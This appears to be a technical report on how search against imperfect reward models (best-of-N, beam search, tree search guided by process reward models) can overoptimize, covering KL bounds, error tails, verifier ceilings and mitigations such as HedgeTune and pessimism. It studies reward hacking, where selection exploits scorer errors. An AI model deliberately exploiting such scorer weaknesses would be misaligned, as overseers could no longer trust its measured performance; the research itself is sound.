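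Best-of-N follows roughly the same pattern. The top-scoring candidate is correct about 52% of the time in a pool of 240, 40% in a pool of 2,600 and 13% in a pool of 15,000, which is hardly better than the 10% for a single random sample.

Making the unfamiliar candidates ten times rarer delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. If they make up 0.1% of the pool, 73% of the candidates above a score of 4 are correct, but only 33% of those above 5 are. The decline would also occur if unfamiliar candidates were correct as often as the others, instead of always wrong. The share of correct candidates would then drop from 57% above a score of 3 to 32% above 5, before recovering slowly in even larger pools.

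*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general result that covers both the constructed case and the case with equal noise. As the pool grows, the accuracy of picking the top score approaches the share of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct, if that share converges. The scorer's average quality doesn't determine this limit, which is 100% with equal normal noise and zero in the constructed case.

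How often a real scorer's top choice is correct can vary a lot between benchmarks. Iyengar selected the solution scored highest by Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, this gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language models acting as judges made the selection. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single call to one judge (46–49%).

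### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can also ruin selection when they are independent of correctness, if their distribution has a heavy tail. This means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Suppose the score is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. If p is the share of correct candidates in the pool and G(x) is the probability that the error exceeds x, the share of correct candidates among scores above x is

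p · G(x − 1) / [p · G(x − 1) + (1 − p) · G(x)]

A correct candidate scores above x if its error is greater than x − 1, while a wrong one needs an error greater than x. The result depends on how much less likely the larger error is. There are three possibilities as x increases, shown below for p = 10%.

| Error distribution | G(x − 1) / G(x) as x increases | Share correct at very high scores |
|---|---|---|
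| Normal | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Stays at 2.7 | Stays at 23% |
| Power law, G(x) = 1/x³ | Falls towards 1 | Falls back to 10% |

Under the power law, 47% of candidates scoring above 2 are correct, but only 13% of those scoring above 10 are. An error large enough to reach 10 is nearly as likely to reach 11, so being correct hardly helps a candidate score that high. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same three outcomes for bounded rewards with independent errors: continued improvement, saturation and a return to the pre-selection average. It also shows that the position of the faulty part of the tail determines the budget at which a decline starts. Similarly, the decline in the constructed case started later when unfamiliar candidates were rarer.

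Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general results for true quality that can take any value. In their setup, the score is the quality plus an independent error, and outputs are selected if their score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without bound.

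They also simulated best-of-N for pools of up to 65,536 outputs. In most simulations, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error, so the score was a good guide for typical outputs. With normal errors, quality kept rising as the pool grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall at a pool size between about 100 and 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, selection never improved quality much.

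This failure doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score contains a normal error only when quality lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the score is exact. Very high scores almost always come from mediocre outputs with large errors, because outputs of exceptional quality are even rarer. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet extreme selection doesn't improve quality. The constructed case with unfamiliar candidates works the same way, except that the share of correct candidates approaches zero, because all the candidates with widely spread errors are wrong.

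Heavy tails also don't guarantee that the highest score will be wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy-tailed distribution of scores if the correct candidates have the dominant tail. If the candidates with widely scattered scores in the constructed case had been correct, almost all of the highest scores would have belonged to correct solutions.

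PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so strictly speaking they cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so mapping them all into the range from 0 to 1 with the same increasing function does not change which candidate wins.

The evidence on actual reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, a reward model trained on preferences between chat responses, and the scores looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's ordinary responses and was so improbable that a frozen policy would practically never write it. But Starling 7B is not a PRM, and a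 distribution of scores can look normal even when the errors are more spread out for some wrong outputs, as in the constructed case. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimization lowered quality in earlier experiments because error and quality are not independent. *Whether or Where?* found harmful errors among high scores on PPE, a benchmark for reward models, concentrated in code generation. The PRM results on MR-BEN fit either view, since 16 candidates per round are too few to reach far into the tail.

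### When the verifier can only accept or reject

Some systems use a pass/fail verifier, such as unit tests for code or a PRM with a fixed cutoff. The search then has no way to choose among the solutions that pass. Much the same happens when a PRM scores many solutions so close to 1 that their order is mostly arbitrary.

Let p be the chance that a sampled solution is correct, t the chance that a correct solution passes and f the chance that a wrong one passes. If the search returns a random solution from among those that pass, then with enough samples its accuracy approaches the share of passing solutions that are correct:

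ceiling = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

For p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, correct solutions that pass and wrong solutions that pass each make up 9% of all samples. The ceiling is therefore 50%, even though the verifier judges 90% of solutions correctly. For a finite number N of samples, Iyengar multiplies the ceiling by the probability that at least one solution passes, which is 1 − 0.82ᴺ in this example.

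| Samples N | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 50% |

Accuracy levels off but doesn't fall, so this is decoupling without overoptimization. Accepting every correct solution would raise the ceiling only from 50% to 53%, while cutting the acceptance rate for wrong solutions from 10% to 1% would raise it to 91%. The ceiling is lower for harder problems because wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by more. With p = 0.01 and the original verifier, the ceiling is 8%.

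*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the loss directly on GSM8K, using 32 fixed samples for each of 512 questions and reversing a random share of a perfect verifier's verdicts. Best-of-32 accuracy was 77.2% with no reversals, 53.1% with 10% of verdicts reversed, 28.7% with 30% and 21.1% with 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. If the policy solved every question 21% of the time, the formula would predict a ceiling of about 71% with 10% reversed. The measured accuracy is lower because solve rates vary, and on the hardest questions nearly every solution that passes is wrong.

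Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had earlier established the ceiling for programs checked by unit tests. They checked programs with the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and judged correctness with much larger sets of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because those contained only whole numbers.

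Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited resampling with those tests could not have matched GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong programs carry a penalty and the search stops at the first program that passes the tests. Their model divides problems into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with a solve rate of 87% per attempt, and the other 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, about 16% of the programs that pass are wrong. The search ends there for most easy problems, so 83% of the problems that go to a second attempt are hard,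 and the share of wrong programs among those that pass rises to 42%. On the third attempt it is 58%. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the search should stop after two attempts. In their measurements with four models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the penalty was four times the reward. Without a penalty, further attempts still solve a few more problems, so the reason to stop early is the penalty rather than a fall in accuracy.

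The ceiling also depends on which model writes the solutions. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed HumanEval's tests more often, with f rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that passing programs from weaker models are wrong more often, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model solved 10% of problems with f = 1.5% and a strong one solved 90% with f = 31%, their ceilings would be 88% and 97%, assuming the tests accept all correct programs.

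For reward models, a similar effect disappeared after recalibration. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed cutoff more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate cutoff for each policy, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19. Developers who switch to a stronger policy should therefore set a new cutoff.

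Checking each solution several times raises the ceiling only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote over k checks lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of his examples, 40% of solutions are correct, and 90% of those always pass while the rest never do. Among the wrong solutions, 60% are plausible and pass any single check with probability 0.75, while the others pass with probability 0.05. One check accepts 47% of wrong solutions on average. A vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because it nearly always accepts the plausible ones, and the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%.

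Voting among eight language-model judges helped more on GPQA than on MATH-500. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' disagreements were more useful, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. Averaging several PRM scores for the same solution should have the same limitation, since it removes only the part of the error that changes from one score to the next.

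## How much selection is too much

Best-of-16 and a search that writes sixteen candidates for every step generate about the same amount of text, but the stepwise search selects much more strictly because it chooses again at every step. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a method selects. Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the returned solutions are from what the policy would write unaided.

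### KL divergence as a measure of selection

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the policy writes solution y in one attempt, and π(y) the probability that the search returns it. Then

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible solutions, and the ratio is how many times more likely the search makes each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a solution from the policy has some property with probability q, and a search discarded every solution without it, the KL would be −log q. This is 2.3 nats for a property shared by one solution in ten and 6.9 nats for one in a thousand.

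For best-of-N, the KL is

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from ranking all possible solutions by score. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile u between 0 and 1, while the best of N samples has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under this density. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the second term.

The formula is exact if no two samples ever have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. Identical samples also count as ties, so the bound is loose when the policy has few possible outputs. In Wahi's example with five outputs, best-of-512 has a KL of 4.88 nats, while the formula gives 5.24. With more samples, the search almost always returns the rarest output, which has a probability of 1 in 200. The true KL therefore levels off at log 200, or 5.30 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. According to *On the Limits of Test-Time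 Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025), people treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues corrected it in 2024.

### Selection at every step

Suppose a search generates 16 candidates for the first step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score, and does the same for each of the next nine steps. It generates 160 steps, or about 16 full solutions, so it uses about as much compute as best-of-16. The KL of a whole solution is the sum of the KLs of its steps, each measured given its prefix. Each choice among 16 candidates contributes at most 1.84 nats, so the ten choices contribute at most 18.4.

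| Candidates per step | Cost in full solutions | KL of best-of-N at this cost | KL after ten stepwise choices | Independent samples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 18.4 | 250 million |

The stepwise search builds one solution from ten parts, each the best of 16 candidates, without generating 250 million full solutions. The policy would rarely generate ten such parts in a row.

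These figures assume that the search keeps a single prefix and that scores never tie. Steps are short, so the policy will often write the same step twice, and each repeat lowers the true KL. Keeping several prefixes also weakens the selection. If beam search keeps 4 of 16 prefixes each round and returns the best of 16 finished solutions, each of the nine pruning rounds makes a prefix at most 4 times as likely, and the final choice makes a solution at most 16 times as likely. The KL is then at most 9 log 4 + log 16, or about 15 nats. This bound is still far above the KL of best-of-16.

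A large KL is not necessarily harmful. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a perfect scorer that passes only correct solutions produces a KL of 6.9 nats, all of which comes from improvement. Selection can also raise the KL through irrelevant choices, such as which of several equivalent wordings a step uses. But selection can do great damage even at a small KL, as when Wahi's second scorer ruined best-of-4 at a KL of no more than 0.64 nats.

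KL limits how much selection can change average quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection can raise its average by at most σ√(2·KL). This allows a gain of up to 1.9σ at 1.84 nats and 6.1σ at 18.4 nats. The same argument limits losses to the same size. The bound therefore allows stepwise search to raise or lower quality much more than best-of-N with the same compute, depending on the scorer.

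### The first measured curve

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the first careful measurements of how true quality changes with KL. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so its three OpenAI researchers treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the winning responses.

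The average gain in gold score over a single sample followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as selection increases. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this form using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, where it still fitted well.

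Larger proxies had a smaller β, which greatly increases the number of samples at which the gain peaks. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats of KL, which best-of-N reaches with about 150 samples. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

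The paper attributes the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the simple noise behind regressional Goodhart would never make the curve turn down.

This experiment differs from search with a PRM in several ways. The proxies predicted preferences between complete responses, not the correctness or value of a step. They were also trained on responses from the same policy whose responses they later scored, whereas a PRM often scores solutions from a different policy than the one that wrote its training solutions. The curve has no lower limit, so the same formula cannot hold indefinitely for accuracy, which cannot fall below zero.

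The curve also describes only best-of-N, and the experiment doesn't support applying it to a ten-step search. Inserting 18.4 nats into the example with β = 0.25 would give a gain of −0.30, which is worse than no search at all. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to produce similar changes in gold score, and the paper warns against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. It lists beam search as future work. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, so comparing beam search with best-of-N at equal PRM scores may be more informative than at equal KL.

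The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached by best-of-N grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling a large dataset raises the peak only slightly. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fitted far better than √M or M. In their theoretical model, the useful amount of KL divergence grows in proportion to log M, so the useful number of samples grows as a power of M.

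### When quality must peak and fall

Khalaf and colleagues study methods with a single setting, such as N, where raising it increases both the average proxy score and the KL. By their definition, reward hacking occurs if the average true reward is lower at all settings above some threshold than at the threshold itself. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, which is the last point at which more selection raises the average true reward.

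Whether a threshold exists depends on how correctness varies along the scorer's ranking. Suppose that 20% of solutions in the lower half of a PRM's ranking are correct, 60% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and 10% of those in the top 1%. The accuracy of best-of-N is the average of these rates weighted by the density N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is a solution's percentile expressed as a fraction.

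| Samples N | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 56% | 53% | 36% | 14% |

The first few samples help because they make the selected solution less likely to score in the lower half. With 64 samples, it scores in the top 1% nearly half the time.

According to the main theorem, which generalizes this pattern, the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true reward at percentile u is 1 + cos(2 log(−log u)), the average oscillates between about 0.85 and 1.15 forever, completing a cycle each time N grows 23-fold. The conclusion does hold when the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the example above.

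Iyengar's result on large pools implies that accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions at the very top of the ranking, so it must eventually fall if correctness declines towards the top. Accuracy need not rise first. If correctness peaked at the 10th percentile and fell from there on, the best N would be below 1, and every extra sample would reduce accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that any actual PRM ranks solutions this way, despite having "inevitability" in its name. Whether one does is an empirical question that depends on the error tails described in the previous section.

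### How HedgeTune chooses where to stop

HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose, estimates the hacking threshold from solutions whose true reward is known. For best-of-N it works as follows:

1. The policy writes many solutions to a set of calibration problems, and the scorer and a source of true rewards both score them.
2. The algorithm converts each proxy score to a percentile u.
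3. It finds the N at which the average of r(u) · (1 + N log u) · uᴺ⁻¹ over all percentiles is zero, where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u.
4. It rounds N to a whole number.

The expression in step 3 is the rate at which the average true reward changes with N. The factor 1 + N log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/N) and negative below it. For N = 16, this cutoff is the 94th percentile. Drawing more samples shifts probability from solutions below the cutoff to solutions above it, and the best N is the point at which this shift stops raising the average true reward. In the example with three groups of solutions, the equation gives N = 5.87, which rounds to 6.

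The method doesn't need the policy's probabilities, but it does need true rewards. A script can supply these for mathematics problems with known answers. For other tasks, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge or a stronger reward model that takes more compute. The extra compute may be acceptable because calibration happens only once. The method also needs many solutions per problem, because a threshold near N = 1,000 depends mostly on the top 0.1% of the ranking. Their main experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The resulting threshold applies only to one combination of policy and scorer, and only to problems like those in the calibration set.

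HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of N samples at random with weights proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 all samples are equally likely, and at very large λ the method always picks the highest-scoring one. The best λ is the value at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the method would return. At a lower λ, higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better, and at a higher λ they tend to be worse. Tuning λ lets a developer keep a large pool of samples without always returning the one with the top score.

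In a test with an artificially corrupted scorer, the scores of the top 5% of 60,000 responses were inversely related to their true quality. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-N raised the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N. With proxies trained on noisy preference labels, tuning avoided the decline in true reward where one would otherwise have occurred. When the proxy's ranking was reversed from the start, the best setting was no selection.

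These experiments all tested selection among finished responses. The best-of-N equation relies on the samples being independent. Beam search has no comparably simple formula because the policy's later candidates depend on earlier selections. A developer can still choose a beam width by testing several on problems with known answers and keeping the most accurate one.

### Pessimism about rare solutions

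Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how good a method can be if nobody can check its answers and only the scorer's average error is known. They measure this error as ε², the mean squared difference between score and true reward on the policy's own samples. The goal is to nearly match the true reward of a target policy π*, such as one that returns only correct solutions, and the shortfall is called the regret.

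The difficulty depends on how much more often the target writes its solutions than the policy does:

C = average of π*(y) / π₀(y) over solutions y written by the target

Huang and colleagues call this number coverage, but this report calls it the "coverage coefficient" because "coverage" was defined earlier as pass@N. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the target is the same policy restricted to correct solutions, every correct solution becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p, which is 50 when p = 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that every method based on sampling and scoring has a worst case in which its regret is at least ε√C/4. A search can therefore go badly wrong on a problem that the policy rarely solves, even if the scorer's average error is small.

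For best-of-N, they prove an upper bound on regret that, apart from constants, has two parts:

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N

R_max is the largest possible reward. The first part falls as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good solution. The second part grows because best-of-N can make a solution up to N times as likely as it was under the policy, and the scorer may overrate that solution. If the scorer overrates 1% of solutions by 0.1 and is exact on the rest, then ε = 0.01. Although this average error is tiny, a pool of 100 contains at least one overrated solution 63% of the time.

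Even at the best N, which balances the two parts, regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the optimal regret is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. These are worst cases over all policies and scorers with the given average error, so a low average error can't guarantee safety at large N, though a particular scorer may still work well there.

The alternative is an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the policy's probability for each solution by a weight:

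w(y) = max{0, (score(y) − λ) / β}

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1 over the policy's samples. Solutions that score below λ are never chosen. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the score, so the highest-scoring solution is favoured but not always chosen. With four samples, the algorithm would choose as follows.

| Score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
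|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 35% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0.02, the algorithm gives the same result as best-of-4, but it diverges from best-of-N as the pool grows. If the policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, λ approaches 0.8, so the algorithm draws from the top 20% of scores and makes no solution more than 10 times as likely as it was under the policy, whereas best-of-1,000 can make one 1,000 times as likely. The full algorithm uses rejection sampling to avoid calculating a probability for every possible solution. It goes through the samples in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

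For a fixed β and a sufficiently large N, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

N does not appear in this expression, so the guarantee never worsens with more samples. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε√C, which matches the optimum up to a constant. Developers usually don't know ε and C, so they would have to tune β on problems with known answers. Accuracy can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

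Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at N = 8,192 with four reward models. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single sample from the policy, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
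| Armo-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Most other differences are within the margins of error, about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues give a good explanation for the small gap. When an answer is simply right or wrong, the target makes every correct solution more likely by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference when the reward also depends on whether the reasoning is correct.

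Limiting how far selection can move from the policy does not correct the scorer's errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove this for a system in which a safety filter wrongly admits some unsafe outputs before a reward model picks one output. If 1% of the admitted outputs are unsafe and the selection has a coverage coefficient of 5, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most about 21%, which would still be a large increase on 1%. If the reward model scored every admitted unsafe output above every safe one, best-of-500 would return an unsafe output 99% of the time. The same inequality applies to wrong solutions that the scorer overrates.

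The best-of-N results of Wachi and colleagues require independent complete samples and explicitly exclude beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Applying pessimism separately at each step of a search would give much weaker protection than applying it to whole solutions. If each step can become at most 10 times as likely, a ten-step solution can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

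## How search leaves the scorer's training data

KL divergence measures how far a search moves from the policy's ordinary solutions, but how well a PRM can judge the results depends on how far the prefixes it scores are from its training examples. A systematic difference between these prefixes and the training examples is a distribution shift, and the unfamiliar prefixes are out-of-distribution (OOD). The policy, the problems, the depth of the prefix and the search itself can each cause this shift, and experiments have tested some of these causes much better than others.

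### Four sources of shift

The training solutions may come from a different policy than the one used in the search, with different notation, step length and typical mistakes. If the PRM estimates value, labels from a weak policy may also be too low for a stronger one, as *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) points out. In that paper, a PRM trained on a weaker model's solutions still helped select among solutions by OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, but the paper also reports reward hacking. Snell and colleagues had trouble of this kind when they used PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, with PaLM 2 as the policy.

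The problems may also be harder than those in the training data or of a different kind. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls this "question OOD" (out-of-distribution) and a change of policy "step OOD". Its method tries to reduce both by giving the PRM similar examples as reference. Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar difficulty levels made guided search less effective.

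A PRM does not always do worse on a subject it wasn't trained on. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used PRMs to choose among eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A PRM trained on mathematics did better than one trained on code on three of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | PRM trained on code | PRM trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
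| HumanEval+ | 81.5% | 84.2% | 86.0% |
| MBPP+ | 73.7% | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7% | 52.3% | 54.2% |

Language models labelled the code steps, so the code PRM may have had worse training data. Choosing from eight finished programs is also a mild form of selection. Still, these results count against the idea that a PRM fails as soon as the subject changes.

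Search can reach prefixes at depths that are rare in the scorer's training data. The PRM800K solutions used in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* average 7.7 steps, whereas Snell and colleagues let beam search run for up to 40 rounds. A PRM trained mostly on short solutions has few examples of a thirtieth step. Early prefixes are common in the training data but reveal little about the final answer.

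The search may keep prefixes that ordinary sampling rarely produces. This can happen even if the process reward model's training solutions come from the same policy, cover the same problems and have the same length.

### Three steps of beam search

Beam search selects among continuations of prefixes it has already selected, so a small preference at each step adds up. Language models tend to continue a text in the style it began in. For example, suppose the policy writes an unusual step 10% of the time after an ordinary step and 40% of the time after an unusual one. Assume also that the PRM's scores have the same average for both kinds of step but twice the standard deviation for unusual steps, that the search keeps four prefixes per round, and that each prefix's score depends only on its latest step.

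In the first round, only the top-scoring quarter of the 16 candidate prefixes survive. About 36% of unusual steps survive, compared with 24% of ordinary ones, so unusual steps rise from 10% of candidates to 14% of survivors. In the second round, the policy continues from these survivors and therefore generates unusual steps slightly more often than it would without the search. After the PRM selects again, 20% of survivors end in an unusual step, and after the third round, 23% do.

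| Share of prefixes | Ordinary sampling | Search keeps 4 of 16 | Search keeps 4 of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step unusual | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| Second step unusual | 13% | 20% | 57% |
| Third step unusual | 14% | 23% | 71% |
| All three steps unusual | 1.6% | 4.7% | 39% |

Each row gives the share at the end of that round. The calculation treats the cutoff score as fixed within a round, so the figures are approximate for small pools. With 64 candidates, only the top sixteenth survive the first round, and unusual steps are about four times as likely as ordinary ones to do so. After three rounds, prefixes that make up 1.6% of the policy's ordinary output account for 39% of those the PRM scores.

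In this example, the scores of the unusual steps are more widely spread, which is enough for the search to favour them even if the steps are correct. The same happens with unfamiliar candidates in best-of-N.

The example also shows that a larger budget doesn't always cause more drift. Snell and colleagues' version of beam search with M = 4 keeps a quarter of the candidates at every budget. Going from 16 candidates to 64 therefore raises the number kept from 4 to 16, and selection within each round is no stricter. Drift should grow mainly when a larger budget adds candidates without increasing the number kept.

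### Why a PRM can be confidently wrong

Training constrains a PRM's scores only on prefixes similar to the training examples. Suppose that careful layout and correct arithmetic always occur together in the training solutions. Network A bases its score on the layout and network B on the arithmetic, both with the same formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(4x − 2))

Here x is layout quality for network A and arithmetic quality for network B. In the training data, x is either 0 for both networks or 1 for both, so their scores are identical, at 0.12 or 0.88, and they have the same training loss.

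Now the search finds a prefix with exceptionally careful layout (x = 2) and wrong arithmetic (x = 0). Network B gives it 0.12, but network A gives it 0.998, which is higher than its score for any training example. The formula approaches 1 as x grows, even far outside the training range, so a score near 1 is not evidence that the PRM has relevant training data.

Comparing several networks that fit the data equally well can expose the problem. If y is 1 for a good prefix and 0 for a bad one, and p is the score from one such network, the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about y into two parts:

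Var(y) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average and the variance are over the networks. The p(1 − p) term is the uncertainty due to chance, often called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the policy succeeds from a prefix half the time, even a perfect PRM can't reliably predict the outcome. The variance of p is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data and should shrink as more data rules out one network or the other.

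| Prefix | Score from A | Score from B | Average | Chance | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, outcome close to a coin flip | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Both prefixes have the same average score and total variance, so only the split in variance shows that the PRM lacks the data to judge one of them.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 1,152 steps and wrote ten critiques of each. The epistemic part of its uncertainty, measured by how much its verdict depended on which critique it wrote, identified its mistakes almost as well as its total uncertainty did. But even the best uncertainty measure was far from reliable. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, it was higher for the wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

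A scorer can also be wrong when its epistemic uncertainty is low. If rollouts often label a certain kind of wrong step as good, every network that fits the labels will score that kind of step too highly, and their scores will be similar.

### Tree search on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) has the broadest comparison of problems familiar and unfamiliar to the PRM. The study used one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same model family. The PRM's training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, so the other 21 problem sets were unfamiliar to it.

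| Method | Mean accuracy | Text generated (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Adaptive greedy search | 71.4% | 143 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.8% | 202 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

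Greedy search keeps only the best prefix after each step. Cinquin and colleagues' adaptive version keeps sampling candidates for a step until the expected gain in the best score falls below a set threshold. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix in the tree. It did poorly mostly because it finished a solution only about half the time.

No tree search significantly beat best-of-8, although beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text and Monte Carlo tree search 11 times as much. Both forms of greedy search were significantly worse than best-of-8. The differences for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significant, but that doesn't establish that these methods were as good as best-of-8.

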